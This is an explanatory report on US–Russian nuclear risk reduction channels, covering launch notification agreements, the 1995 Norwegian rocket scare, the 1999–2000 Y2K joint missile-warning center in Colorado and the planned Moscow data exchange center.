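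The committee counted eight messages, four in each direction, of which only three were substantive. In the first, the United States referred to its public statement of October 7, which had blamed Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee, and to the scanning of state election systems. According to NBC's sources, the United States also declared that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applies in cyberspace. A senior intelligence official called the message "muddled" because it drew no clear line and named no consequences. The United States then sent more technical details. Moscow denied any connection and said some of the same activity had also targeted Russia.

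Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, saw the use of this line as an answer to the frequent Russian complaint that Washington was not using official channels, not as an escalation. She thought Obama had already delivered the real warning in person when he met Putin in China on September 5.

Officials disagreed about whether any of this worked. CyberScoop's *Washington believes they stopped Russian hackers with a press release* reports that James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress in November that Russian activity seemed to have "curtailed" since the October 7 statement. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, replied that the hackers had mostly finished by then and that nobody had deterred them. DW's *Obama warned Putin over US elections* quotes Obama crediting his own conversation with Putin. Rice thought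 the warnings had some effect but admitted that no one could be certain.

Clapper and Obama both attributed the improvement to something that had happened weeks before the October 31 message. The message was the last of at least five warnings, so it probably added little. The channel worked in that Moscow answered and the two sides exchanged written statements. But it was designed to clear up misunderstandings, and the Americans were accusing Russia of doing something on purpose. A government that has done so has every reason to deny it, whichever channel is used.

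The centers have carried little cyber traffic since. Daniel's figures show 26 cyber notifications from 2017 to 2022, including messages to and from European partners as well as Russia.

### The channel after New START

In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START and tied its return to an end of American support for Ukraine. The United States kept sending its treaty notices voluntarily until June, hoping to bring Russia back, and then stopped. The two countries had exchanged 2,073 New START notices in 2022, between five and six a day, but by the summer of 2023 neither was sending them.

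The link itself stayed open. Both governments said they would keep announcing missile launches under the 1988 agreement. In May 2023, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the two sides periodically tested their communication channels, and Daniel confirmed that the operators were still exchanging service and test messages several times a day.

Russia also used the channel during its war against Ukraine. In November 2024 it struck Ukraine with an experimental intermediate-range missile, a type the 1988 agreement does not cover. According to a Pentagon briefing that Hygo News reposted, Russia notified the United States shortly beforehand "through nuclear risk reduction channels". The Pentagon described the missile as based on a Russian ICBM, the RS-26, so the United States might well have mistaken the launch for something worse from satellite data. This is perhaps a better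 example of the centers' value than the September 11 message, because relations were terrible and the launch was a real attack on a country that the United States was arming.

New START expired on February 5, 2026. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Washington had not responded to a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits informally. Its expiry ended the legal basis for the twice-yearly data exchanges and the running notices about strategic forces, which Russia had already stopped providing. The 1987 agreement is separate from New START and remains in force unless one side gives a year's notice. The duty to announce ICBM and SLBM launches does not depend on New START either.

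The channel therefore remains legally in force but has far fewer messages to carry, though nobody seems to have published traffic figures since the treaty expired. The two-hourly tests would keep the equipment working and the operators on duty, but they give translators and the agencies that messages are passed on to little practice with real messages. But an unusual message might stand out more on a quiet line, so it is hard to predict how the lower traffic would affect communication in an emergency.

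The two governments may find new uses for the link. On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and Chinese President Xi Jinping announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks after meeting in Shenzhen, but their joint statement set out no steps, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

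## Advance notice of missile launches

In May 1988, about two months after the American risk reduction center opened, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other in advance of every long-range missile launch. A 1971 agreement between them had required notice of only some launches.

### From some launches to all of them

The Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 required notice only of launches that would leave the launching country's territory toward the other side. A 1972 agreement on incidents at sea requires each side to warn pilots and ships to stay out of an area of international waters before its missile comes down there. According to the U.S. Department of State's commentary on the 1988 launch notification agreement, these warnings need not identify the hazard, so the other side might not learn from them that a missile launch was planned.

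SALT II, the 1979 treaty on long-range weapons, would have required advance notice of any multiple ICBM launch and of any ICBM launch that left national territory, in any direction. It would not have covered single ICBMs that stayed over national territory, such as Soviet test shots to Kamchatka, or SLBMs, which can give the least warning time. Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, so the requirement never took effect.

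In November 1982 Reagan proposed that both sides announce all launches of ICBMs, SLBMs and intermediate-range land-based missiles. Alberque and colleagues report that Moscow refused to consider such measures outside a complete arms treaty, and by the end of 1983 it was refusing to schedule further talks. After negotiations resumed, the two delegations wrote very similar notification clauses into the joint draft of START, the new treaty on long-range weapons.

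The clause became a separate agreement in about two weeks. According to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988), American officials suggested in mid-May 1988 that the two sides take it out of the START draft and agree on it at once. The American START negotiator then gave his Soviet counterpart a text. The Soviets accepted the idea on Sunday, May 29, and returned a very similar draft. The two foreign ministers signed the agreement in Moscow on Tuesday, May 31. Reagan was there for a summit that week, and the wish to have something to sign probably helped.

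Separating the clause from START, which the two sides did not finish until 1991, also protected it. START added useful details, such as the radio frequencies on which a missile would broadcast its flight data, and covered ICBMs that carried objects into space. Those additions lapsed when the treaty expired in December 2009, but the 1988 duty to give notice continued.

### A notice and how an officer would use it

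Under the 1988 agreement, each side must notify the other of any ICBM or SLBM launch at least 24 hours ahead, through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. The notice gives the planned date, launch area and impact area, and is valid for four days, counting from the planned date. If the sender postpones the launch within those four days, or cancels it, it does not have to send another notice.

The sender gives the impact area as geographic coordinates, either the boundary points of a zone or the center and radius of a circle, and decides how large the area is. For a land launch, the sender names the launch area. For a submarine launch, the sender can name just a sea or bay, or one quadrant of an ocean, which avoids revealing the submarine's position. The sender does not have to give the hour of the launch or the missile's type or route.

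The two governments consult when both want to discuss problems or possible amendments. The agreement has no end date, and either side can leave with 12 months' written notice.

According to Meduza's *Russia test-fires ICBM toward Kamchatka* (2026), Russia's Defense Ministry announced on August 28 that it had launched a solid-fuel ICBM from Plesetsk, in northwestern Russia, to the Kura test range on the Kamchatka peninsula. Governments keep launch notices confidential, so the example notice below, based on this test, is invented except for the approximate positions of the two sites.

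| Item | Entry | What the agreement requires |
|---|---|---|
| Time of sending | August 26, 15:00 | At least 24 hours before launch |
| Planned date | August 28 | The date, but not the hour |
| Launch area | Plesetsk, about 63° N, 41° E | The area, for a launch from land |
| Impact area | Circle of 50 km radius around 57.3° N, 161.8° E | Coordinates; the sender chooses the size |
| Last valid day | August 31 | Four days, counting from the planned date |

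The American center translates the notice and passes it on, and the warning officers should have it before the launch. Suppose a satellite then detects a hot exhaust plume near Plesetsk on August 29. The officer on duty first checks the date. The launch is a day late, but the notice is still valid, and the launch point matches.

The officer next checks the missile's heading. A missile launched from Plesetsk toward Kamchatka flies northeast, while one aimed at Washington would fly northwest and one aimed at the missile silos in Montana would fly a little west of north. Satellite data should therefore be enough to distinguish a test from an attack on the continental United States within the first few minutes. After the engines burn out, the missile's speed and direction determine the rest of its path, so computers can predict where it will land and the officer can compare that point with the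 circle in the notice.

If everything matches, the officer can treat the launch as the announced test. If something does not match, the response depends on what it is:

- **The missile flies on September 3.** The notice has expired. The likeliest explanation is a delay that somebody forgot to report, and a query through the centers should settle it.
- **Two missiles fly.** One of them may be the announced test, but nobody has announced the other. The officer would want to know quickly where both are heading.
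- **The missile flies northwest.** This is the worst case, because either the test has gone badly wrong or the notice was a cover for an attack. The 1976 code ATOM 444, for failed launches that the other side could misinterpret, was meant for the first possibility.
- **There is no notice at all.** The sender may have broken the agreement, or the notice may be sitting on a desk somewhere between the center and the warning officers.

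The last case shows a drawback of the system. If every test comes with a notice, an unannounced launch is more alarming than it would have been before 1988, so a notice that doesn't reach the right people could do more harm than having no agreement.

A launch that matches an advance notice could still be an attack disguised as a test. But a government would gain little from this deception, because the notice would cover one launch, from a place the other side would be watching, and a first strike would need hundreds of missiles.

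The comparison is less precise for submarine launches. If a notice names a quadrant of the Pacific, a launch almost anywhere in that quarter of the ocean would fit it, so the officer must rely mostly on the number of missiles and their direction.

### The compliance record

Alberque and colleagues found no reported disruption of the agreement since 1988. Almost all the evidence for this comes from officials' statements, because the notices are confidential. But the lack of reported problems is stronger evidence here than it is for the 1971 duty to report unexplained warning signals, because each side's satellites can detect the other's ICBM launches. If either government had often launched without notice, the other would have known, and would probably have complained in the last few years, when relations have been very bad.

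In October 2023, eight months after Russia suspended New START, its Foreign Ministry said Russia was still sending launch notices. The State Department wrote in April 2025 that the 1988 agreement and a 1989 agreement on exercises "remain in force independent of New START".

The notice that Russia sent before its November 2024 strike on Ukraine makes more sense as a voluntary warning than as one required by the launch notification agreement. In TASS's *Russia expects US to continue warning about ballistic missile launches as well*, Ryabkov presented it as an example of Russia honoring the agreement, but the agreement does not cover the type of missile used, the Oreshnik. He also said that Russia sent the notice "shortly before" the launch. If that means less than 24 hours, the notice would have been too late even if the agreement had applied. Moscow presumably did not want to give Ukraine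 a day to prepare.

The United States and Russia appear to have kept notifying each other of missile launches after New START expired on February 5, 2026. The 1988 agreement requires these notices regardless of New START, though confusion over the treaty's expiry could have ended them. In TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* (2026), published the day the treaty expired, the Russian military analyst Igor Korotchenko described the notices as a New START practice and urged both governments to continue them.

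On March 4, the United States launched an unarmed Minuteman III ICBM from California. B92's *Moscow admits* (2026) reports that Ryabkov, asked whether Washington had given notice, answered that the 1988 agreement "is working". His answer suggests that Russia had received notice, though he did not say so directly. In August, the Russian Foreign Ministry said that Russia sends launch notices to the United States on a mutual basis, according to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026).

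The agreement has probably lasted because it requires so little. Each side would detect the other's launches anyway, so a notice reveals little beyond the timing. Each side benefits when the other complies, and violations would be easy to notice. Neither government has had a strong reason to stop giving notice, even when it was looking for ways to show displeasure.

### Launches the agreement does not cover

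The 1988 agreement does not cover rockets that put objects into space, unless the rocket is itself an ICBM or SLBM. This gap is significant because a space launch vehicle can look much like a missile in the first minutes of flight. Alberque and colleagues write that the two countries exchange notices of space launches. They may be doing so voluntarily or under the Hague Code of Conduct, an international arrangement from 2002.

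The agreement also omits shorter-range missiles. Reagan's 1982 proposal had included intermediate-range ones, but by May 1988 the two governments had agreed in the INF Treaty to destroy their land-based missiles of that class, so announcing their launches presumably had little point. The INF Treaty ended in 2019, and the omission now matters, as the Oreshnik shows. A memorandum of December 2000 would have covered most space launches and many shorter-range missiles, but the two governments never put it into practice.

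Finally, the agreement binds only two countries. It gives them no advance notice of Chinese or North Korean launches, and an unannounced one could worry either of them.

Several other agreements fill parts of these gaps. In September 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 14 days' notice, through the centers, of one major heavy-bomber exercise each year. Such an exercise can look much more like preparation for war than a single missile test does, because many crews and aircraft move at once. Like the launch agreement, this one began as part of the START negotiations and is now separate from any arms treaty.

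The Hague Code has the most members. It grew out of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that restrict missile exports. They wanted a standard that countries outside the group would also accept. In 1999, Russia promoted a rival plan that included security guarantees for members and an international center to detect launches and share the data with everyone. Alberque and colleagues think the plan's complexity and the bitter arguments over missile defense probably doomed it.

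The Code's 145 subscribers promise to announce launches of both ballistic missiles and space launch vehicles, giving the general class of rocket, the launch window, the launch area and the planned direction. The class and direction would be useful to a warning officer, and the 1988 agreement requires neither. But the Code is looser in other ways. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) notes that it sets no clear deadline and does not firmly define which missiles it covers.

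Compliance has also been worse. Russia started sending notices under the Code in 2004 and stopped in 2008, citing US noncompliance as one reason. The United States, which had been waiting for the 2000 arrangements to take effect, sent its first notices under the Code in June 2010. Subscribers keep the notices confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how well the Code works today. China, Pakistan, North Korea, Iran and Israel have not joined.

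Under an October 2005 agreement, India and Pakistan must each give at least 72 hours' notice before a five-day window in which they plan to test a surface-to-surface ballistic missile. The notices go through foreign ministries and embassies, not a dedicated office. Unlike the US–Soviet agreement, this one also restricts the tests themselves. Missiles may not fly within 40 kilometers of the border or land within 75 kilometers of it, so a test should not look as if it is heading for the other country.

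The two countries exclude cruise missiles and missiles fired from submerged submarines from advance notice. They also allow several launches in one window, which could make it easier to hide an attack among tests. Officials on both sides told Alberque that the other side had failed to announce some launches.

Russia and China have had an agreement on launch notices since 2009, which the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium describes as operational. China therefore accepts the principle, at least with a friendly government, but it has refused a similar agreement with the United States. Alberque and colleagues say Beijing is worried about operational security and intelligence gathering. The worry is reasonable, because a day's notice gives the US Navy time to send ships and aircraft to record the flight. Washington and Moscow tolerate this because each can do the same to the other,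 but China may think it would get less in return.

This disagreement became public in 2026. Jiji Press' *41 Nations Call for Advance Notice of Missile Launches* (2026) reports that a Chinese nuclear submarine launched what appeared to be an SLBM toward the Pacific on July 6. Taiwanese sources put the impact about 300 kilometers east of Tonga. Australia, Japan and New Zealand confirmed that China had told them beforehand, but the State Department complained that China had notified the United States only a few hours ahead and with too little detail. China's notice of an ICBM test over the Pacific in September 2024 had raised hopes that it was becoming more open.

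On August 11, the United States and 40 other countries called on all states that launch ICBMs, SLBMs or space launch vehicles to give at least 24 hours' notice. Norway's mission in Geneva published the text, which combines the deadline of the 1988 agreement with the contents of a Hague Code notice. China's ambassador for disarmament, Li Chijiang, rejected the appeal. In Global Times' *China rejects US-led statement on missile test notification, warns against ‘political manipulation’* (2026), he describes China's notices as acts of goodwill, which suggests that Beijing does not consider them a duty. Russia also criticized the appeal, although it already gives the United States most of what the 41 countries asked for.

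Launch notices would be an obvious subject for the dialogue on nuclear risks that Trump, Putin and Xi announced in November. According to the Arms Control Association, Xi's statement at the summit left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts in their arsenals. The omission is a possible but weak sign of flexibility.

### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

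The best-known failure of a launch notice involved a research rocket from Norway, which was not a party to the 1988 agreement. On December 21, 1994, the Norwegian foreign ministry wrote to the embassies in Oslo about a scientific campaign at the Andøya rocket range, on the country's northwest coast. Scientists planned to launch three rockets between January 15 and February 10, on whichever mornings suited their research. Two were small meteorological rockets, and the third was a four-stage Black Brant XII for studying the northern lights.

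The letter gave the coordinates of the launcher and the areas where each stage would fall, the last of them near the North Pole. The launch window was 27 days, compared with four in a US or Soviet notice. The letter's stated purpose was to help ships avoid falling debris. The ministry asked the embassies to inform their national authorities and said that no reply was necessary, so Norway had no way of knowing whether the information had reached radar operators.

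The Black Brant took off on January 25. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022), officers at the Olenegorsk radar station in northwestern Russia detected what looked like a four-stage missile, similar in height and range to an American Trident II SLBM. They did not know about the notice. The track also matched an attack that Russian planners feared, in which a single high-altitude explosion would blind their radars. Within minutes, the Russians worked out that the rocket was flying away from their territory.

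It is still unclear what happened to the notice. It may have been lost between the embassy, the foreign ministry and the military, or it may have arrived without anyone seeing why it mattered. Andøya had launched more than 600 rockets by then, and an official could easily have taken this for another launch of the same kind, although the Black Brant was much bigger than anything launched there before. A better channel would fix only the first problem. To fix the second, the notice would have needed details that meant something to a warning officer, such as the height the rocket would reach or the missile it might resemble.

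*The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (Russia Matters, 2020) compares several widely differing accounts of the danger. Peter Vincent Pry, a former CIA official, called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age" because President Boris Yeltsin had opened the briefcase from which he could order a nuclear strike. EUCOM, the US military command for Europe, claims on its website that Russia "almost launches a nuclear attack".

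Russian specialists mostly saw little danger. Vladimir Dvorkin, who directed a Defense Ministry research institute, said there had been none at all. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote that the warning reached Yeltsin's briefcase automatically, but that officials resolved it within minutes and the alert reportedly never reached the crews at missile bases. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, doubts that the warning reached Yeltsin that day. He finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day, and rates the danger at three out of ten.

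The alarming version depends heavily on Yeltsin's remark that he had used the briefcase for the first time, and he had reasons to say so. The war in Chechnya was making the Russian army look weak, and a Russian newspaper suggested that he wanted to remind the West of his nuclear weapons. The warning forces also had an interest in looking indispensable, since the Strategic Missile Forces were trying to take over part of their organization. Podvig's lower estimate seems more convincing, although it rests on conversations with people who knew the system rather than on documents. He points out that Russian forces were not set up to launch in response to a single missile, and that their standard procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian territory.

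Relations between Moscow and Washington were fairly good in January 1995, which made it easier to assume that the radar track had an innocent explanation. During a crisis, the same track would have been more frightening, and the officers would have had the same few minutes to identify it. The incident strengthened the case for sharing warning data directly between the two countries, so that officers would not depend on a letter having reached the right office a month earlier.

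## The temporary joint warning center of 1999–2000

American and Russian officers first watched missile-warning data together in the last days of 1999, at an air base in Colorado. This short-lived arrangement was a small part of a much larger one that the two presidents had promised in 1998.

### The promise of September 1998

The *Joint Statement on the Exchange of Information on Missile Launches* (Clinton and Yeltsin, 1998), issued at a summit in Moscow on September 2, 1998, committed the United States and Russia to a continuous exchange of data from their warning systems. Each government already announced its own planned launches under the 1988 agreement, and under the new plan it would also share what its sensors detected, including launches by third countries.

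Clinton's adviser Robert Bell had explained the details a day earlier, in the White House's *Press Briefing by Robert Bell* (1998). The two governments would exchange data, almost in real time, on ballistic missiles and space launch vehicles anywhere in the world. Each would process its own satellite and ground radar data before sharing it. They had not yet decided how detailed the data should be, or whether to add a joint center where officers could answer questions about each other's data and call home to clear up anything ambiguous.

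A reporter asked Bell repeatedly whether a government could leave out particular launches. Bell declined to speculate, and Edward Warner, the Pentagon official who led the military talks, said only that this was "not the general direction". The concern was reasonable, because raw sensor signals are of little use until they are processed, and whoever processes them can also remove information.

Bell gave the Norwegian rocket of 1995 as one reason for the plan. Another was the state of Russia's warning system, which was short of money and had just lost a radar at Skrunda, in Latvia. North Korea had also launched a Taepo Dong-1 rocket on August 31, 1998, and Bell said this was the kind of launch the United States would have reported to Russia. He hoped the exchange would be running before Clinton left office in January 2001, but that deadline was too late for the computer date problem of January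 1, 2000.

### Why a blank screen was the main worry

The year-2000 fault, or Y2K, arose because many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so "00" could mean 1900 or 2000. A program comparing two satellite readings taken ten seconds apart, just before and just after midnight on December 31, 1999, might date the later reading almost a century before the earlier one, and then discard it, produce nonsense or stop.

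*Year 2000 (Y2K) Computer Problem*, by the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, identified several places where the Y2K problem could do harm, including the sensors and the systems that combine their data. It also pointed out that a command center with perfect software could still fail if it lost electricity or communications.

Few officials thought the fault could launch a missile. Warner told a Senate hearing in September 1999 that a failure would probably make the Russian system "lock up", leaving it less able to launch, according to the U.S. Senate's hearing record, *Y2K & Russia* (2000). Officials were more worried about the warning system. Deputy Secretary of Defense John Hamre says in Nextgov's *U.S., Russia form Y2K nuke center* (1999) that Russian screens "could go blank".

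A blank radar screen is dangerous because an attacker might want to cause one. Peter Vincent Pry, then on the staff of the House Armed Services Committee, told the Washington Times that the year-2000 danger was much exaggerated, but he worried that Russian generals might mistake a radar blackout for the first wave of an attack. A false report of missiles would be at least as dangerous, and Bruce Blair of the Brookings Institution, a former Minuteman launch officer, argued that Russia's main option for firing its missiles was to launch on warning.

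The direct links Moscow could use to ask Washington about a doubtful signal were also at risk. Senator Christopher Dodd said at the hearing that six of the seven would fail without repairs. The two governments replaced software at both ends and prepared backup circuits.

Warner also said the joint center could "allay the concerns of the public". He said experts in both countries considered failures in the warning systems extremely unlikely. The Pentagon may therefore have wanted the center partly to reassure the public and partly as a first step toward the larger project.

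### Agreement, withdrawal and agreement again

The Pentagon was already planning a site in Colorado Springs to train Americans for the permanent exchange. An unnamed official quoted in the Department of Defense's *US-Russia Shared Early Warning Agreement* (2000) said "a bright guy" suggested also using it for the New Year. Warner took the proposal to Moscow in February 1999.

Accounts from February 1999 differ on whether Russia had agreed to the joint center. *Russia, U.S. to Set Up Joint Early Warning Center* (Garamone, 1999), from the Pentagon's news service, reported that it had. Warner was more cautious in his February 25 briefing, excerpted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US and Russia Cooperate on 'Millenium Bug' Nuclear Threat* (1999). He had only an unofficial response from staff officers and was waiting for an answer to his letter. The same day, Vladimir Yakovlev, the head of Russia's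 missile forces, spoke of a "preliminary agreement", with the location still undecided. He wanted terminals in both countries.

On March 2, 1999, Major General Vladimir Dvorkin, a Russian Defense Ministry researcher, said that the risk of a wrong decision rises with international tension. On March 26, two days after NATO began bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo, the ministry withdrew from all year-2000 projects with the United States. The two sides canceled an April session of the talks meant to reduce the risk of such a decision and did not resume them until August.

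On September 13, Defense Secretary William Cohen and his Russian counterpart, Igor Sergeyev, signed a statement setting up the Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability. Sergeyev said Kosovo had thrown relations "way back" (Kozaryn 1999, *US and Russia Will Share Early Warning Missile Launch Data*). Officials settled the last details in October, about ten weeks before the deadline.

The resulting plan was narrower than the original one. In February, Russian staff officers had raised the possibility of supplying their own data. By September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Staff Missile Center*, Russian officials had balked at showing Americans the strengths and weaknesses of their system. Warner said the talks had not got far enough to persuade them. Both explanations may be right, since the war took away months in which he might have persuaded them. The plan also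 dropped the idea of sending American officers to a Russian center for the New Year.

| | Plan of September 1998 | Colorado, 1999–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose data | Both countries' | American only, though Russia could report by telephone |
| Launches covered | Ballistic missiles and space launches worldwide | Launches worldwide with a range of 500 km or more |
| Where officers would see the data | National centers, perhaps also a joint one | One room in Colorado |
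| Duration | Continuous, with no end date | About two weeks |

### The room at Peterson Air Force Base

The center occupied part of Building 1840, an ordinary office block at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado Springs. The United States paid for it, including the Russians' expenses. Estimates of the cost range from $4.5 million to about $8 million.

Hamre said the Pentagon had modeled the center on the air traffic control center in Cold War Berlin, where Soviet, French, British and American controllers worked side by side. The comparison only partly fits, because the Berlin controllers were guiding the same aircraft and had to agree every day, while the officers in Colorado would have to agree only if an alarm sounded.

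Scoblic reports in *Departments of Defense, Energy Open Centers in Russia* that testing ended in late November and that an Air Force official expected the building to open on December 10. The Russian officers were due to arrive the week before Christmas. The joint watch began on December 30 and ran around the clock until mid-January, with January 15 as the planned last day. Advance reports put the number of Russian officers at 18 or about 20, and the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, counted 19 on New Year's Eve.

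Each shift had three American officers, three Russian officers and two American military translators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side*, which sent a reporter to the center. Their data came from NORAD's command post under Cheyenne Mountain, a few miles away. For any launch they would see seven facts:

- when the missile took off
- where it took off
- its direction
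- when it would land
- where it would land
- the type of booster
- whether there was one missile or several

These are much the same facts a warning officer would want to compare with a launch notice. The crews were also testing a prototype website where the two countries could post planned launches.

The Americans filtered the data by sending the room finished NORAD reports instead of raw sensor signals and by excluding launches of less than 500 kilometers from the joint watch. The Russians could view the reports but not alter them. The Russian officers could not enter Cheyenne Mountain. In Deseret News' *NORAD to search the skies on Jan. 1 for errant missiles* (1999), Lieutenant Colonel Greg Boyette, who had taken part in the negotiations, attributed this to "residual distrust" and added that the Americans had not asked the Russians to concede too much either.

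A red telephone on a secure line connected the Russians to a command center in Moscow, and the Americans had their own voice link to NORAD. If a Russian satellite had indicated missiles coming from Montana, an officer in Moscow could have called the Russian officer in Colorado and asked what the American screens showed. The officer in Colorado would have checked, questioned the Americans at the next desk if necessary, and answered.

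The center's line to Moscow would have been much faster than the hotline. Both people on it spoke Russian, so nobody had to translate a formal message, and the president did not have to approve the reply. But Moscow would still have had to decide whether to believe what the American screens showed. The line could also carry news of other events, such as an aircraft straying off course after a navigation failure.

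The arrangement would have helped less if the American system had malfunctioned instead. The American officers had no screen showing Russian warning data, so they would have relied on the Russian officers to tell them by voice what Russian sensors had detected. The Russian officers could pass on only what Moscow chose to tell them.

### What the officers saw

The Colorado center had one launch to discuss, which its own rules excluded. On December 31, American satellites detected three short-range Scud missiles that Russian forces had fired into the breakaway republic of Chechnya. Nextgov's *Koskinen says U.S. all clear for now; Russian scud a Y2K dud* (1999) reports a launch in the afternoon, apparently Washington time, which would be within a few hours of midnight in Moscow (4 p.m. in Washington). People had been dreading an unexplained Russian launch that close to the date change.

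American officials quickly said that the Scud launch was part of the war in Chechnya and had nothing to do with the year 2000 computer problem. One told reporters that seeing Scuds fired there had become routine. The missiles flew well under 500 kilometers, so the joint procedures did not require the crews to consult or call Moscow about them. This suited both governments, because Washington was criticizing the war and the Russian officers would have had to discuss it with their American hosts. As a result, the two governments learned very little about how the crews would work together from the one real launch near the date change.

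Yeltsin resigned that day, and authority over Russia's nuclear weapons passed to Vladimir Putin as acting president. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions*, the news surprised the officers in Colorado, including the Russians.

At a noon briefing on January 1, 2000, the Pentagon official Peter Verga said the center had processed no incidents that met its criteria and that the repaired hotlines had worked (Department of Defense, *DoD News Briefing*, 2000). NORAD and its sister commands found seven minor faults in about 440 systems (Nouis, *Commands smoothly transition to 2000*, 2000). For instance, some space surveillance sites changed to the correct day but still showed the year as 1999.

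The most serious failure that the Pentagon announced was in an American system. Shortly after midnight Greenwich time, a ground station stopped processing data from a reconnaissance satellite system, and the Pentagon could not use the satellites' data for two to three hours. Hamre said the early-warning satellites had worked throughout. He would not name the system or the site, and reporters complained that the Pentagon had not mentioned the failure at a briefing the night before. Nobody asked whether the Russian officers had heard about the failure, though they did not need to know because it had no bearing on missile warning. The episode suggests that a government is likely to withhold information about a fault in a secret system, even on a night set aside for openness about faults.

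### How much the trial proved

Hamre called the center "an act of reassurance" that had worked as planned, and it probably did succeed as reassurance. But it was a very weak test of whether joint warning prevents mistakes, because officials had expected a quiet night with or without it.

The center's practical achievement was modest. Officers from the two countries spent several months writing a joint concept of operations, which set out how the teams would interact and handle particular events. They then ran mixed shifts around the clock for about two weeks, with working translation and a secure line to Moscow. Nobody had done this before with missile warning. An official who briefed reporters that June said it had left good working relationships.

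The circumstances also made cooperation unusually easy. Neither government had caused the date fault, so neither was embarrassed to prepare for it. Both would face it on the same night, and Russia could accept a commitment that would end in January. Most dangerous warnings lack these advantages because they come unpredictably, and the side that receives one may suspect the other of causing it.

The officers never had to deal with a false warning, so it is unknown whether the Russians in Colorado could have persuaded Moscow to doubt its own sensors, or whether they would have tried. Blair called the center "just a Band-Aid" that drew attention away from the decay of Russia's control over its arsenal. That criticism seems a little harsh for a center that cost so little, though he was right that it repaired nothing in Russia.

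The center also never operated during a crisis. The nearest evidence is the Kosovo war, which stopped the negotiations for about five months. A center that was already open and useful to Moscow might still have survived such a crisis, when it would have been most needed. Warner told the senators that a program through which the United States helped Russia secure and dismantle nuclear weapons had continued throughout the war. That program had been running for years and brought Russia money and equipment, and the Russians thought it worth keeping.

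The most telling gap was the lack of Russian data. A two-way exchange was central to what Clinton and Yeltsin had promised, but Russia joined only after the Americans dropped it for the temporary center. Russia saw American warning reports and revealed almost nothing, so its agreement to take part is weak evidence that it would have accepted the full plan.

Many of the people who had worked on the temporary center moved on to the talks about a permanent one in Moscow. The Americans kept the Colorado site to train the officers they expected to send to Moscow.

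## The planned joint warning center in Moscow and why it never opened

On June 4, 2000, less than five months after the joint watch in Colorado ended, Clinton and Putin signed a memorandum in Moscow that promised a permanent center there. Officials said in the White House's *Press Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Early Warning System Agreement* that the talks had run on and off since 1998 and that the two sides, with the summit as their deadline, had finished them "just within the last week or so". The full text, the White House's *Memorandum of Agreement Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2000), specifies the number of digits in a launch report and the number of kitchen staff, but not who would pay taxes on the equipment or who would be liable for accidents.

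### What the officers would have seen

Each country would have processed data from its own satellites and ground radars at home and sent finished reports to the Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) "in a time frame that is near real time, if possible". The memorandum sets no maximum delay, although a delay of a few minutes would use up much of the time a leader has to decide how to respond.

Neither side would have told the other which sensor a report came from. This would have protected secrets about the sensors, which Russian officials had been unwilling to share in 1999. But it would also have made the reports less useful, because the receiving officer could not have known whether both a satellite and a radar had detected the launch or only one of them.

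A report on a ballistic missile had seven entries, and they match the facts that NORAD supplied in Colorado. For the Russian ICBM test from Plesetsk to Kamchatka in August 2026, an American report might have looked like this, with invented times:

| Entry | Format | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Launch time | Hours and minutes, UTC | 09:12 |
| Launch place | Latitude and longitude, to the minute | 62:56, 040:35 |
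| Class of missile | One of six classes, or "other" | ICBM |
| Azimuth, the compass direction of flight | Degrees clockwise from north | 036 |
| Impact area | For the two sides to agree later | – |
| Estimated impact time, if known | Hours and minutes, UTC | 09:36 |
| Number of missiles | Single or multiple | Single |

The latitude entry runs from 00 to 89 and does not indicate north or south, an omission that testing would presumably have revealed. Reports on space launches leave out the impact entries.

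Each side would have reported the other's launches as well as its own, so an ordinary American test should have produced two reports. Officers could have compared them to learn how much the two systems usually differed. But if Russia sent no report on an American launch, the Americans could guess that Russian sensors had missed it. Russia's satellite coverage had large gaps in 2000, and a year or two of missing reports might have given the Pentagon a fairly good map of them, even if Russia never named a sensor.

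If a Russian satellite had given a false warning by mistaking sunlight on clouds for missiles from Montana, as a Soviet satellite did in 1983, the rules, read literally, would have required Russia to report the launch to the center. The Americans there would have had no matching report. The reporting formats have no entry for "we have launched nothing", so the officers would have had to talk to each other.

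Article 2 of the memorandum makes the "efficient resolution of possible ambiguous situations" one of the center's main tasks, but an appendix leaves the procedures to a later agreement. The preamble cites false warnings as the reason for the project, so these procedures were a major matter to postpone, even if the officers could reasonably have worked out the details during the test period.

### Three phases

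The two sides planned to widen the exchange in steps.

| Phase | Launches each side would report | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| I | ICBMs and SLBMs of either country, and their space launches "with rare exceptions" | None beyond the definitions of ICBM and SLBM |
| II | Also other ballistic missiles of either country | Range over 1,500 km or peak height over 500 km |
| III | Also ballistic missiles of third countries | Range or peak height over 500 km, and a path over the United States or Russia or an impact there |
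| III | Also space launches of third countries | Initial direction that crosses the United States or Russia within the first half-orbit |
| III | Also any third-country launch that the other side might misinterpret | The reporting side's judgment |

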